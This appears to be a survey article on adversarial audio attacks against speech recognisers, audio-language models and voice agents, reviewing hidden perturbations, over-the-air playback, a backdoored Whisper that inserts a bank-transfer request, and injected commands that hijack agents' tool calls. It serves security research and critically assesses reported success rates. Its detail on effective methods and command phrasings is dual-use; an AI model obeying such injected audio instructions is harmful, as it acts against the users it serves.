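Peak loudness is a poor guide to what people notice because it doesn't account for masking. A limit on peak loudness alone lets d be as loud in a pause as under a loud vowel. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) bases its case for masking-based limits on this weak link between simple distance measures and audibility.

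A masking threshold replaces the single number with a separate limit for each moment and each pitch:

loudness of d at (time, pitch) ≤ masking threshold of x at (time, pitch)

*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) computes this limit by dividing the recording into short overlapping slices and measuring the power of each slice at each pitch. It then picks out the peaks strong enough to hide other sounds. Each peak raises the threshold of hearing around its own pitch, with less effect on pitches further away. Combining these effects with the threshold of hearing in silence gives the limit for that slice.

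The search for d then minimises a sum of two terms:

(mismatch between the output and t) + α × (average excess of d over the threshold)

The second term counts only the places where d is too loud, and α sets how much they matter. Making d quieter where it is already hidden brings no benefit, so the search can move the change to wherever the recording covers it best. As a result, d may even have more total power than under a plain limit, while people hear less of it.

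The threshold in silence is hard to apply to a file, because a file has no fixed loudness until somebody plays it. Both Qin's team and Schönherr's assumed loud playback, with the strongest component of the recording at about 95 dB. Most people play recordings more quietly, which makes faint additions harder to hear, so the assumption probably works against the attacker.

Schönherr and colleagues took their thresholds from the MP3 format. They had white-box access to Kaldi, a widely used open-source recogniser, and fed it files directly. They also varied how far d could exceed the threshold, which shows what better hiding costs. These figures are for 72 speech recordings, with the same amount of computation at every setting:

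| Permitted excess over the threshold | Word errors in the hidden text | Measured audible excess |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold used | 2% | 10.1 dB |
| 50 dB | 7% | 6.7 dB |
| 40 dB | 11% | 6.5 dB |
| 30 dB | 16% | 5.9 dB |
| 20 dB | 36% | 5.5 dB |
| 10 dB | 93% | 4.7 dB |
| 0 dB | 138% | 3.1 dB |

The error rate can exceed 100% because Kaldi may add words, including those of the original sentence. With a permitted excess of 10 dB or less, Kaldi failed to transcribe most of the hidden text. But when the researchers let the search run much longer and chose texts short enough for the recording, the attack usually succeeded even at the strictest setting. The worst result was 9 failures in 100 music files, with no excess permitted. With 40 dB permitted, only 2 of 100 speech files failed. The paper's headline success rate of "up to 98%" therefore matches one of the looser settings.

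In the same experiments, the signal-to-noise ratio sometimes conflicted with the masking measure. Successful files made with no permitted excess had a worse average ratio (19.4 dB) than those made with 20 dB of permitted excess (21.8 dB), so a paper that reports only this ratio may misrank its own attacks.

Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a more modern recogniser built entirely from neural networks, again with white-box access. They altered 1,000 recordings so that Lingvo would transcribe each one as a chosen full sentence of about the same length as the original. Lingvo produced every target sentence perfectly, although it had transcribed only 59% of the unaltered recordings without an error. Listeners who heard one file at a time reported noise in altered files hardly more often than in unaltered ones.

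### Models that generate text

Audio-language models can respond to a hidden change directly, without a transcript. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) gave early demonstrations on two open-source chatbots, LLaVA and PandaGPT. Only PandaGPT accepts sound, so their audio evidence comes from a single model.

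The researchers first added a spoken instruction to the recording, but this did not work on these models. They then used white-box access to compute a change to the recording that made PandaGPT begin its reply with text of their choice. One such reply was a phishing message. Another was an instruction to keep mentioning Italy, which the chatbot followed for the rest of the conversation because its earlier replies form part of its input. PandaGPT could still answer questions about the original sound.

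The researchers set no limit on the size of the changes and did not try to conceal them. The user could also see the planted instruction in the chatbot's first reply. They presented individual examples without a success rate, which show that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

Whisper, the recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, also generates text one piece at a time, until it produces a special marker that ends the transcript. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, searched for a sound that would make it produce that marker first. The 0.64-second sound they found is universal, meaning that an attacker can place it in front of any speech without knowing what the speaker will say, whereas Carlini and Wagner had to compute a new change for each recording.

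They made one such sound for each of eight Whisper models, and each sound silenced its model on 97.8% to 99.7% of unseen recordings. A random sound of the same length had no effect. The attack failed mostly on long recordings, and even then the transcript lost much of its text. On three other collections, including television broadcasts and talks, the success rate stayed above 90%. When the task changed from transcription to translation, the attack still silenced the smallest model at least 94% of the time, but it silenced the medium model on only 10% to 51% of recordings, depending on the language.

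The sound is short and fairly quiet, but it covers the whole frequency range about evenly, so Raina and colleagues expect it to resemble static. A listener might well hear it without becoming suspicious. They also expect that a sound made for one Whisper model is unlikely to silence another that the attacker has not studied. They did not test the largest Whisper model.

An empty transcript cannot contain a command, but it can hide harmful speech from software that screens recordings by checking their transcripts.

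### What holds for newer models

Universal attacks also work on language models that take speech as input. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) describes short sounds that either silenced such a model or made it ignore its written instruction and perform a different task, with success rates above 95%. Some of the sounds worked only when the speaker was of a particular gender or used a particular language. An attacker could use such sounds to suppress only some people's speech, which would make the fault harder to notice in testing.

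*Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) describes a universal attack that requires less access than earlier ones, because the attacker needs the parameters of the acoustic encoder but not those of the language model behind it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues demonstrated hidden instructions on PandaGPT, and in 2026 Chen and colleagues tested similar ones on thirteen models.

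The evidence for plain transcription is thinner. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports that speech altered using Whisper-small also caused errors in smaller and larger Whisper models. People who transcribed the altered speech got only 5.5% of the words wrong. The models' errors were untargeted, however, and Whisper was already four years old. Masking thresholds remain in use. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025), for instance, applies them to software that removes noise from speech. But none of these papers repeats the 2019 result, a chosen sentence hidden under a masking threshold, on a recogniser released in 2025 or 2026.

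### Altering the recogniser instead of the sound

An attacker who can tamper with the model doesn't need to change the sound at all. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) retrained speech models so that one person's ordinary voice sets off a command. They used two minutes of recordings of the actor Judi Dench, plus cloned speech, to train a Whisper model to add a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to her transcripts. The model added the request for 93% of new recordings of her (the abstract gives 97%) and under 2% of other people's. Four language-model agents then received samples of the altered transcripts in a test environment and made the transfer in 48% to 82% of cases, depending on the agent. In a simpler test, where a fixed phrase replaced the whole transcript, the method worked on 90% of Dench's recordings but only 50% to 68% of those of four other actors. Further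 training on clean speech almost entirely removed the behaviour from Whisper, but one round only lowered the rate in the audio-language model Qwen2.5-Omni from about 46% to 32%. Because the recording is unaltered, neither a careful listener nor a detector of altered audio could find the attack in it, though the added request does appear in the transcript.

### From a file to a working attack

Feeding an audio file directly into a model shows that the flaw is in the model itself. When Lingvo transcribes a sentence that nobody spoke, the cause cannot be a microphone, a room or background noise. But this method leaves out most of what a recording goes through on its way to a real agent.

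Carlini and Wagner's altered recordings stopped working when a loudspeaker played them to a microphone. Qin and colleagues added simulated room echo to both those recordings and their own masked ones, and none succeeded. An agent that reads uploaded files doesn't depend on sound travelling through a room, but the files may still be compressed. When Schönherr and colleagues converted their files to MP3, Kaldi no longer produced the hidden text correctly, though it did not recover the original sentence either. Carlini and Wagner could make changes that survived MP3 compression, but those changes were about 15 dB louder.

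A model on a researcher's computer also differs from a finished product. Schönherr and colleagues partly reverse-engineered an Amazon Echo's software and concluded that it used Kaldi, but they did not attack the device. The Echo's version of Kaldi would have been trained and configured differently from theirs, and a perturbation computed for one model may not work on another.

Most of these experiments also gave the attacker white-box access, which is realistic for Whisper and other published models but not for a closed service. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) attacked a speech classifier without white-box access and succeeded 87% of the time, though a classifier is a simpler system that chooses among fixed labels. In *SirenAttack*, Du, Ji and colleagues (2019) found that commercial recognisers from Google, Microsoft and IBM also misinterpreted some of the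 audio they had altered. SirenAttack's black-box method needed the model's confidence in every possible answer, which a voice agent does not normally show its users.

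## Hidden changes played through the air

A hidden change that works when the audio file is fed directly to the recogniser usually fails when the file is played aloud, because the loudspeaker, the room and the listening device all alter the sound before it reaches the recogniser. Carlini and Wagner accepted that this limited the real-world threat from their altered recordings, but they expected later researchers to find changes that survive playback. Several teams have since done so, mostly at short range and with louder changes.

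### What a recording loses in a room

Loudspeakers and microphones handle some pitches better than others, so any part of the change at a badly handled pitch arrives weakened or not at all. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) lists static and background noise as further causes of this loss, and notes that the noise-like commands of 2016 worked only through the loudspeaker their designers had used to make them.

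Echo does more thorough damage. A microphone receives a sound directly and then again after each reflection. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019), in *Imperio*, describe the result as a weighted sum:

recorded sample n = h₀xₙ + h₁xₙ₋₁ + h₂xₙ₋₂ + …

Here x is the sound the attacker plays, and each h is how strongly the room returns it after a certain delay. These strengths depend on the walls, the furniture, the people present and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, so an attacker can't know them exactly in advance. If sound takes 0.42 seconds to fade by 60 dB and the device records 16,000 samples a second, about 6,700 earlier samples contribute to each new one.

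The attacker also can't choose when the device starts recording, so the recogniser may split the sound at unexpected points. Many devices then process the recording. *Devil's Whisper* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes recognisers that discard very quiet passages before analysing the rest. Noise suppression and compression also remove faint detail, which makes up almost all of a well-hidden change.

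Recognisers still handle ordinary speech fairly well under these conditions. The one used by Qin and colleagues correctly transcribed about 85% of the words in unaltered speech in the simulated rooms where every unprepared attack failed.

### Preparing for many rooms at once

Attackers respond by looking for a change that works on average across many versions of the recording, with different echoes, noise and timing. The idea comes from research on images, in which Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier mistook for a rifle from almost every angle. A change that has to work in many rooms can't depend on details that survive in only one, and it usually has to be louder to make up for what gets lost.

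Qin and colleagues tested this only in simulation. Their recordings produced the target sentence in 63% to 65% of tests in simulated rooms that they had not used to prepare the recordings. They could then make 81% of these recordings less noticeable with a masking threshold, but success fell to about 50%. They state that the recordings do not fully work through a real loudspeaker, although *Devil's Whisper* later cited the study as a success in the real world.

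### Playback in real rooms

*Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (Yakura and Sakuma, 2018) and *CommanderSong* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) hid short commands in music and played them in real meeting rooms. *Imperio* prepared its recordings using simulated rooms, then played them in a real laboratory with adjustable echo and in three ordinary rooms. All three had white-box access to an open-source recogniser. *Devil's Whisper* attacked commercial assistants in two real meeting rooms with only black-box access.

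| Study | Target | Distance | Plays | Counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yakura and Sakuma | DeepSpeech | 0.5 m | 10 per recording | Exact phrase | 100% for six selected recordings |
| Yuan and colleagues | Kaldi, using an iPhone as microphone | 1.5 m | Not stated | Each correct word | 60–96% |
| *Imperio* | Kaldi | About 2–4 m (ordinary rooms) | 5 per recording | Exact text | 1 or 2 of 20 recordings per room |
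| *Devil's Whisper* | Four commercial assistants | 5–50 cm; up to 2 m for the Echo | 30 per command | Device obeyed at least twice | 39 of 40 commands |

Yakura and Sakuma's 100% success rate applies to recordings they selected because those recordings had worked. For each pairing of a music clip with a phrase, they played 500 successive versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours. They reported the quietest version that succeeded every time through both a loudspeaker and an FM radio. A recording chosen this way might do somewhat worse in another ten plays. The phrases were also only two or three words long.

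The percentages in *CommanderSong* measure words, so a command can score high without ever being recognised in full. One of the two commands had ten words and scored 90% through the best of three loudspeakers, the score it would get if Kaldi misheard one word every time. A different loudspeaker lowered the other command's score from 96% to 60%. Yuan and colleagues also tried three short commands on iFLYTEK, a commercial recogniser widely used in China, without access to its model. Two worked every time, and the third failed on iFLYTEK's phone app. None of the altered songs they tried on DeepSpeech worked, even when given to it directly as files.

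*Imperio* ran a harder test, at greater distances and in several rooms. In the laboratory, up to 5 of 20 recordings produced the exact text when echo was lowest, and no more than 2 did when it was highest. There were 2 successes in the lecture room and 1 each in the meeting room and the office. When the researchers hid the loudspeaker under a table or put it outside an open door, a single recording worked across all three rooms.

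Schönherr and colleagues argue that one working recording is enough, because an attacker can make many and keep the best. That is reasonable if the attacker can first test them on the same recogniser in similar conditions. The researchers also conclude that preparing a recording for rooms in general works better than preparing it for the particular room. The general approach produced fewer word errors, but each approach yielded 6 fully successful recordings out of 60, so knowing the room seems to help the attacker little.

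### Assistants on sale to the public

The headline result of *Devil's Whisper* is that 98% of commands succeeded. That figure includes ten phrases that the researchers recorded on a phone and sent to IBM's transcription service, and it counts a command that worked twice in 30 plays the same as one that worked every time. Adding up the individual plays for the four assistants gives a less uniform picture:

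| Assistant | Commands that worked | Successful plays of those commands | Weakest and strongest command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 10 of 10 | 40% | 4 and 19 of 30 |
| Google Home | 9 of 10 | 69% | 6 and 28 of 30 |
| Microsoft Cortana | 10 of 10 | 49% | 6 and 29 of 30 |
| Amazon Echo | 10 of 10 | 59% | 6 and 30 of 30 |

Overall, slightly more than half of the plays succeeded. An attacker using the weakest command would need about five plays for an even chance of success, if each play is independent.

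The researchers also tested whether the hidden change worked better than quiet speech. They mixed an ordinary spoken command into the same song at the same relative strength, and the assistant never responded to seven of the eight commands in ten tries each. The altered songs from *CommanderSong* failed in all 80 tests on these assistants, so success on a recogniser whose parameters are public is weak evidence that an attack will work on a closed product.

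Testing on files can also understate the danger. Only four of the ten Amazon commands worked when submitted as files to the company's transcription service, but all ten worked when played through the air to an Echo. The researchers suggest that the Echo may require less evidence to accept a command.

The attack's success depended heavily on conditions such as volume, distance and the brand of loudspeaker. One command to Google Assistant failed on the phone used for the other commands and worked only after the researchers switched to another phone and loudspeaker. Seven recordings worked on Apple's Siri in January 2019 but had stopped working by July. By then, ordinary speech mixed with music also mostly failed on Siri, so the researchers think Apple had changed how Siri processes speech with music behind it.

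*PhantomSound* (2023) reported black-box attacks through the air on five popular voice-controlled devices. The attacks took minutes to prepare. The 2019 tests were therefore not an isolated result, though an attacker may have to repeat the preparation whenever a company updates its model.

### Noise aimed at an audio-language model

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2-Audio with white-box access. They published the study at EACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference.

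The researchers computed noises lasting two or four seconds to make the model write one of three texts: a wake phrase, the wake phrase with a request to delete calendar events, or the wake phrase with a request to send money. The noises worked every time when fed in as files. The model had no calendar or bank account to act on, so success meant only that it wrote the chosen words. It also received the noise without any user speaking.

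In the playback test, a laptop played the noise, an iPhone 15 recorded it, and the researchers gave the recording to the model. Noise made without any preparation never worked, and preparing for uncertain timing and background noise did not help. The attack worked only when they also prepared for missing parts of the frequency range. It then succeeded in 70% of trials at first, and in 100% when they combined all three kinds of preparation. The uneven frequency response of loudspeakers and microphones therefore seems to have been the main obstacle.

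Those percentages come from ten outputs the model generated with different random seeds. They measure how consistently the model responded to recorded noise, not how often a fresh playback would succeed. The paper does not state the distance between the laptop and the phone.

The researchers designed a different noise to disrupt the model while a user was talking. In 2,000 short speech files, it changed an average of 55 words for every 100 in the transcript, compared with 21 for random noise of similar strength. For the playback test, the researchers recorded 25 speech clips with the noise and generated four outputs from each. They measured perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the text it writes, with 1 meaning complete certainty. It averaged about 1 for clean speech, 3 with random noise and 14 with the attacker's noise. In one clip, a sentence about Peter crouching in the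 front seat became "Peter, look at the front of this dino." The results varied widely between outputs, and there is no overall figure for wrong words in this test.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* tested a speech recogniser by playing 100 utterances indoors to smartphones facing the loudspeaker. The recogniser got 7% of the words wrong in unaltered speech and 78% in altered speech.

Sadasivan and colleagues describe their attack as transferable, but they tested it only on Qwen2-Audio. Giving the model a new system instruction that included an order to ignore background noise was a poor defence. The noise for the wake phrase still worked every time, and average perplexity under the disruptive noise fell only from 14 to 12.

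Processing the sound worked much better. These are the success rates for the wake-phrase noise after each treatment:

| Treatment | Original file | Recording of the playback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sampling rate changed by 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at full strength | 70% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at 75% strength or less | 100% | 100% |
| Compression with EnCodec, a neural network | 0–50% | 0% |

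The file and the recording both worked perfectly when unaltered, but the recording was easier to disrupt. Playback apparently left the attack with little margin for error. Phones and calling apps routinely suppress noise and compress speech, so the attack might fail on a real product even without a deliberate defence. However, the researchers warn that attackers who expect a particular kind of processing can prepare for it, as the researchers did with timing.

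### The price in loudness

*CommanderSong* offers the clearest comparison because it used the same two commands both as audio files and played through the air. The changes were about 15 dB below the song in the file versions and less than 2 dB below it in the versions made for playback. The playback changes therefore had more than 20 times the power and were nearly as strong as the music. Yuan and colleagues also found that a song prepared for more noise sounded less like the original and more like the spoken command. With enough of this preparation, people can recognise the command.

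*Imperio* reports that using masking thresholds to make the change harder to hear raised word errors in the laboratory from 33–42% to 63–70%. Yakura and Sakuma found a smaller effect with a pop song. A version about 6 dB quieter than the one that always worked still succeeded in 90% of plays through a loudspeaker and 70% over the radio. An attacker who can try repeatedly may therefore prefer the quieter version. Listeners often noticed something odd about recordings like these, though they rarely made out the command.

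An attack can be quieter if the attacker better anticipates what the sound loses when played through the air. When Yakura and Sakuma left echo out of their preparation, one phrase needed a change 2.6 times as powerful as the music. When they included echo, a change with about an eighth of the music's power was enough. Better models of rooms and devices could make future attacks quieter than the 2018 recordings.

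### Are these attacks practical?

The experiments consistently show that changes not prepared for playback in a room fail there, that preparation can make some of them work, and that a different loudspeaker or device can make them fail again. Their success rates can't be ranked, because *CommanderSong* counted correct words, *Imperio* counted exact texts and *Devil's Whisper* counted obeyed commands, and the texts and distances differed as well. The noise levels are also hard to compare, because *Imperio* measured them after the room had added its echo. "Over the air" can also describe very artificial conditions. The recordings for *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a study of systems that verify speakers' identities, come from a soundproof studio with the microphone 30 cm from the loudspeaker.

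*Devil's Whisper* provides the strongest evidence that these attacks are practical, because real assistants obeyed the commands at ordinary listening volume even though the researchers had no access to the assistants' internal workings. The evidence applies to an attacker who controls a loudspeaker near a known device and can play the sound several times. Ultrasonic attacks have worked from farther away, but they usually need special equipment, whereas any television or radio can play audio containing a hidden change.

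Yuan and colleagues go further, claiming that altered songs could reach millions of people through broadcasts and online videos. They showed that a command could survive a YouTube upload and work on a phone up to half a metre from the loudspeaker, and that another phone recognised it from a radio. Even a low success rate could be enough for a broadcast attack, since a few devices in every hundred would still be many. But the same sound would have to work in rooms and on devices that the attacker had never tested. *Imperio* comes closest to testing this, but its counts don't show whether any one recording worked in more than one of the ordinary rooms.

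Sadasivan and colleagues show that a noise played through the air can make a model output chosen words. They don't establish whether the noise would still work while a user was speaking, or whether an agent with tools would act on those words. Liu and colleagues have since played several kinds of attack to agents, some from as far as 5 m away.

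## Attacks on agents that can use tools

An agent that receives a false transcript may run a web search, download a file or send an email before a person has had a chance to read the transcript and ignore it. The damage depends on which tools the agent has and what it can do with them without asking for approval.

An agent uses a tool by writing text. The developer gives the language model a list of tools, each with a name and the details it needs, such as an address and a message for an email. When the model writes a call in the right format, ordinary software runs it and returns the result to the model. That software does not check who prompted the call, so an attacker who can make the model write a particular call can make the agent carry it out. The bank-transfer request that Krčo and colleagues planted in transcripts worked this way. It reached the agents inside the user's own message,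 with nothing to show that it came from someone else.

Some tests of audio-language models assess only their answers. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models* (2025) adds malicious sound to question-answering tasks and illustrates failures such as factual errors, irrelevant replies, toxic content and poor decisions. Two studies from 2026 also gave the models tools. In AudioHijack, published in April, Chen and colleagues hid changes in audio files. In AudioAgentSecurity, published in July, Liu and colleagues added commands to the user's own speech.

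### Choosing how the reply begins

The AudioHijack attacker can alter the audio but not the user's request. Like Bagdasaryan and colleagues in 2023, Chen and colleagues computed a change to the audio that makes the model begin its reply with text the attacker chose, but they also tried to hide the change. The method works even on models that don't follow spoken instructions.

The opening words of a reply affect the rest of it because they become part of the model's input. If the reply begins with an agreement to download a file, the model will most likely continue with the tool call that downloads it. The attacker can also make the model write the tool call directly.

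Both the altered recording and the user's request influence the model's reply. As the model writes each word, it gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others, a process called attention. When an attack failed, attention had shifted from the recording to the user's request. The researchers therefore prepared each recording using many sample requests and favoured changes that increased attention to the audio. On Voxtral-Mini, recordings prepared using a single request succeeded in 18% to 65% of tests with other requests, depending on the misbehaviour and the method. Recordings prepared using many requests succeeded in more than 77%.

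### Thirteen models and six kinds of misbehaviour

Chen and colleagues tested altered recordings on 13 open models. The recordings made the models claim that they could not hear the audio, refuse a harmless request, state a false fact, show a phishing link, adopt a persona such as a pirate, or misuse a tool. The researchers tried each recording with 100 user requests that they had not used to prepare it.

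The experiments tested the first five kinds of misbehaviour in 13,000 trials. Three other language models judged whether the intended behaviour had occurred, and average success rates ranged from 84% to 94%. Only SpeechGPT, the model with the small sound vocabulary, resisted consistently, with attacks succeeding 15% to 42% of the time. VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni sometimes stated the false fact and then corrected it.

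Only three of the models could use tools. The researchers gave them tools for web search, file download, calendar listing and email. In one version of the attack, the planted text was the exact tool call. In the other, the model first agreed to the action in plain language and then had to write the call itself. The calendar-and-email task used only the second version, because the email's content depends on what the calendar returns.

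| Action | Planted text | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | Exact call | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| Search the web | Plain language | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Download a file | Exact call | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Download a file | Plain language | 86% | 78% | 89% |
| Read the calendar, then email it | Plain language | 95% | 83% | 59% |

The study's headline range of 79% to 96% comes from this table and covers three fairly small models, not all thirteen. The calendar-and-email task averages 79% over those models, and searches with an exact call average 96%.

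The exact call made little difference to searches but raised the average for downloads from 84% to 93%. Chen and colleagues conclude that these models complete a tool call more readily than they follow a plain instruction to make one because developers have tuned them heavily to produce structured output.

The length of the user's request barely affected the attack's success rate, which fell slightly when a spoken request exceeded about 100 tokens (the word-sized pieces in which models count text). Users therefore can't protect an agent by phrasing their requests more fully.

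### From planted words to a sent email

Voxtral-Mini's 59% on the calendar-and-email task is the lowest score in the table. Chen and colleagues calculate each tool score by multiplying three shares:

score = P(call) × P(format) × P(execution)

P(call) is the share of trials in which the model called the tools. P(format) is the share of those calls with correct syntax. P(execution) is the share of correctly written calls that ran with the right tool name and details. Each share counts only the trials that passed the previous step, so the product is the share of all trials in which the attack succeeded. For Voxtral-Mini:

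0.63 × 0.97 × 0.96 ≈ 0.59

Voxtral-Mini made the calls in 63% of trials, wrote them correctly in about 61% and completed them in about 59%. Nearly all the failures came at the first step, because the model often asked the user to confirm before it sent the email. Ultravox-v5 made the calls in 96% of trials on the same task. If Voxtral-Mini had made them as often, it would have completed them in about 89% of trials.

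Voxtral-Mini wrote the attacker's text in 89% of trials, so judging the attack by the model's words alone would have overstated its success rate by 30 percentage points. The actual test counted every request for confirmation as a failed attack, though a real user might have agreed to it.

Tool misuse is also more fragile than the other misbehaviours, because a small error can invalidate a tool call. Developers can adjust how randomly a language model chooses its words. When the researchers increased this randomness on Voxtral-Mini, tool misuse fell faster than the other misbehaviours.

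### Longer recordings

The altered recordings in the main tests lasted 15 seconds, much less than a meeting. To test longer ones, Chen and colleagues altered a single 15-second stretch of recorded company earnings calls:

| Length of recording | 1 min | 3 min | 5 min | 7 min | 9 min | 10 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 97% | 85% | 76% | 73% | 63% | 58% |

The altered part shrank from a quarter of the recording to a fortieth, leaving more ordinary speech to weaken its effect on the model. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised the success rate to 89%, so a recording's length alone offers limited protection.

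These figures come from Gemma-3n, the smallest of the 13 models, and from the misbehaviour in which the model claims it can't hear the audio, which requires no exact address or tool call. In a separate test on Voxtral-Mini, shortening the altered clip reduced the success of phishing links and tool misuse more than that of other misbehaviours, so attempts to trigger an email from a long recording might succeed less often than the attacks in the table. The researchers' hardware could not handle recordings of more than ten minutes, so they did not test the typical hour-long meeting.

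An attacker can prepare a recording fairly quickly. The one-minute version took 32 minutes to compute, and the ten-minute version took 107 minutes. Futurism's *The Quiet Place* quotes the lead author, Meng Chen, as saying that half an hour of preparation is enough and that the attacker can then reuse the signal no matter what the user says.

### Services from Microsoft and Mistral

Chen and colleagues next sent altered recordings to three commercial services: Microsoft's hosted Phi-4-Multimodal, and Mistral's Voxtral-Mini and Voxtral-Small. They had prepared the recordings on open models they ran themselves. They supplied the same four tools but did not know how the services presented them to the models.

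| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral-Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral-Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it can't hear | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses a harmless request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a false fact | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Shows a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The first two services run close relatives of models that the researchers had already attacked, so these results mainly show that an attack can also work on a hosted product. Voxtral-Small is a stricter test of transfer because, although it shares Voxtral-Mini's audio encoder, it has a different language model with about eight times as many parameters. Tool misuse still succeeded in 41% of trials, but phishing links succeeded in only 14%, probably because the model has to reproduce a web address exactly.

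The shared encoder may explain much of that success. *SoundBreak* (2026), which studied audio attacks on models that take three kinds of input, found limited transfer between models and encoders. Chen and colleagues also say their attack does not yet transfer well across model families.

The researchers sent the services only examples that had already worked on their own copies, 50 for each misbehaviour. A new recording would probably succeed less often. With so few trials, the difference between 58% and 65% could easily be due to chance, though the difference between 65% and 41% probably is not.

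Chen and colleagues tested hosted models with four tools they had defined themselves, though they call these services "commercial voice agents". They did not attack a finished assistant connected to somebody's real calendar, and they acknowledge leaving out integrated platforms and devices. They reported the flaw to both companies.

AudioHijack needs access to the target model or a closely related one, so for now it cannot attack services with no open counterpart. The researchers sent every recording as a file rather than playing it in a room. Audio changes not prepared for playback have consistently failed in rooms, so these results are weak evidence that the attack would work on an agent listening through a microphone. They apply more directly to agents that receive sound digitally.

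### Commands spoken over the user

To test their black-box attack, Liu and colleagues wrote 200 pairs of instructions, one from the user and one from the attacker, for eight settings, including home control, banking, navigation and software development. In one pair, the user wants to adjust the air conditioning and the attacker wants to switch off the burglar alarm.

The researchers generated the user's and the attacker's voices with a speech synthesiser. They disguised the attacker's voice in ten ways and mixed it with the user's, which gave them 2,160 samples. They also amplified and compressed the attacker's voice to help keep it intelligible in the mix, and began each command with a phrase designed to make the agent treat what followed as its next instruction. Phrases implying that the user's task was finished worked best, succeeding in 61% of cases. Phrases imitating the model's own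 reasoning succeeded in only 20%, mostly on models that reason in writing before they answer.

The researchers tested 11 models in a sandbox with more than 50 simulated tools. Another language model, Qwen-Max, compared each agent's behaviour with and without the injected command and helped to label the result. The attack succeeded in 49% of cases on average, and in 69% on Gemini 3 Pro, the most vulnerable model. The results varied far more by method:

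| Method | Average success | Success on Gemini 3 Pro | User's request completed (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inaudible** | | | |
| Ultrasonic carrier | 82% | 92% | 12% |
| High frequency | 71% | 87% | 34% |
| **Audible but distorted** | | | |
| Pulses | 76% | 91% | 18% |
| Noise texture | 49% | 74% | 18% |
| Scrambled spectrum | 33% | 66% | 33% |
| Inverted spectrum | 8% | 26% | 42% |
| Whisper | 6% | 16% | 23% |
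| **Audible speech, hard to follow** | | | |
| Foreign language | 72% | 91% | 17% |
| Dialect | 56% | 71% | 28% |
| Changed speed | 42% | 79% | 27% |

The two inaudible methods averaged 76% and the eight audible ones 43%. The overall figure of 49% therefore depends on how many methods of each kind the researchers included, but an attacker would choose one that works. Foreign-language speech did almost as well as the inaudible methods, and it needs no special signal processing.

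Most attacks kept the agent from completing the user's own request. Agents completed 76% of users' requests without an attack, but only 25% with one. They completed fewer as the command covered more of the user's speech, often under 20% when it covered more than three quarters. Attack success held steady or rose as the overlap grew, so the attacker doesn't need to find a pause in the user's speech. A user whose request failed would have a reason to check what the agent had done.

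Even failed attacks disrupted the agents' work. Whispered commands succeeded only 6% of the time, but the agents completed just 23% of users' requests while someone was whispering. In at least 70% of these trials, the agent carried out neither the user's request nor the attacker's command.

The sandbox shows which instruction an agent chose, but not whether a real product would allow the action. Its simulated tools included one that corrupts all of a user's media files, which a responsible developer would not offer. Liu and colleagues warn that a recorded tool call does not prove that a deployed agent would take the same action.

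### How can a file contain ultrasound?

The 82% success rate for the ultrasonic carrier is hard to interpret because the main benchmark used digitally mixed files. Many speech models take in audio at 16,000 samples a second, which is too few to represent anything above 8 kHz. An ultrasonic command would be lost before it reached such a model unless something first turned it back into speech.

In a real attack, the microphone's distortion turns the ultrasonic signal into an audible voice in the recording. Liu and colleagues give a formula for the signal an attacker would transmit, but they don't give the sampling rate of their files or say how they represented the microphone. They may have simulated its distortion or recorded real ultrasound through a microphone. Either way, the file would contain an audible voice, and the 82% would measure how readily the models obey a second speaker.

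The files might instead contain an error called aliasing, in which high frequencies reappear as false lower ones because software lowered the sampling rate without first removing them. Phones have a filter to prevent this, so a model's response to such a file would not predict its response to ultrasound in a room. The same uncertainty affects the high-frequency method. The benchmark's inaudible results are therefore weak evidence about inaudible attacks, although they make up two of the strongest rows in its results.

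### Tests in real space

The physical experiments provide better evidence on ultrasound. Liu and colleagues aimed an ultrasonic loudspeaker at a Doubao AI Smartphone, a Chinese phone whose assistant can operate other apps, while 20 volunteers talked to it. The phone carried out the attacker's command in about 60% of the inaudible attacks. This rate is lower than the 76% average for the two inaudible methods on audio files, but the phone was not among the 11 models in the benchmark, so the difference may not be due to playing the attacks through a loudspeaker.

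The researchers also varied the attacker's position. Attacks generally succeeded less often from farther away, and the drop was larger for inaudible commands than for spoken ones. For foreign-language commands, they report one outcome for each of three unnamed models at 2, 3, 4 and 5 m. Ten of these twelve attacks succeeded. The attack on one model failed at 3 m but succeeded at 4 and 5 m, so chance probably mattered more than distance.

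To test the effect of angle, the researchers kept the loudspeaker half a metre from the device and moved it around in 15-degree steps, repeating each configuration 20 times. The average success rate fell from 69% directly in front to 28% at a right angle. Some combinations of model and method still reached about 50% at the side, so an attacker doesn't always have to aim carefully. But the average covers all ten methods, and the inaudible commands may have accounted for much of the fall because ultrasound travels in a narrower beam than speech.

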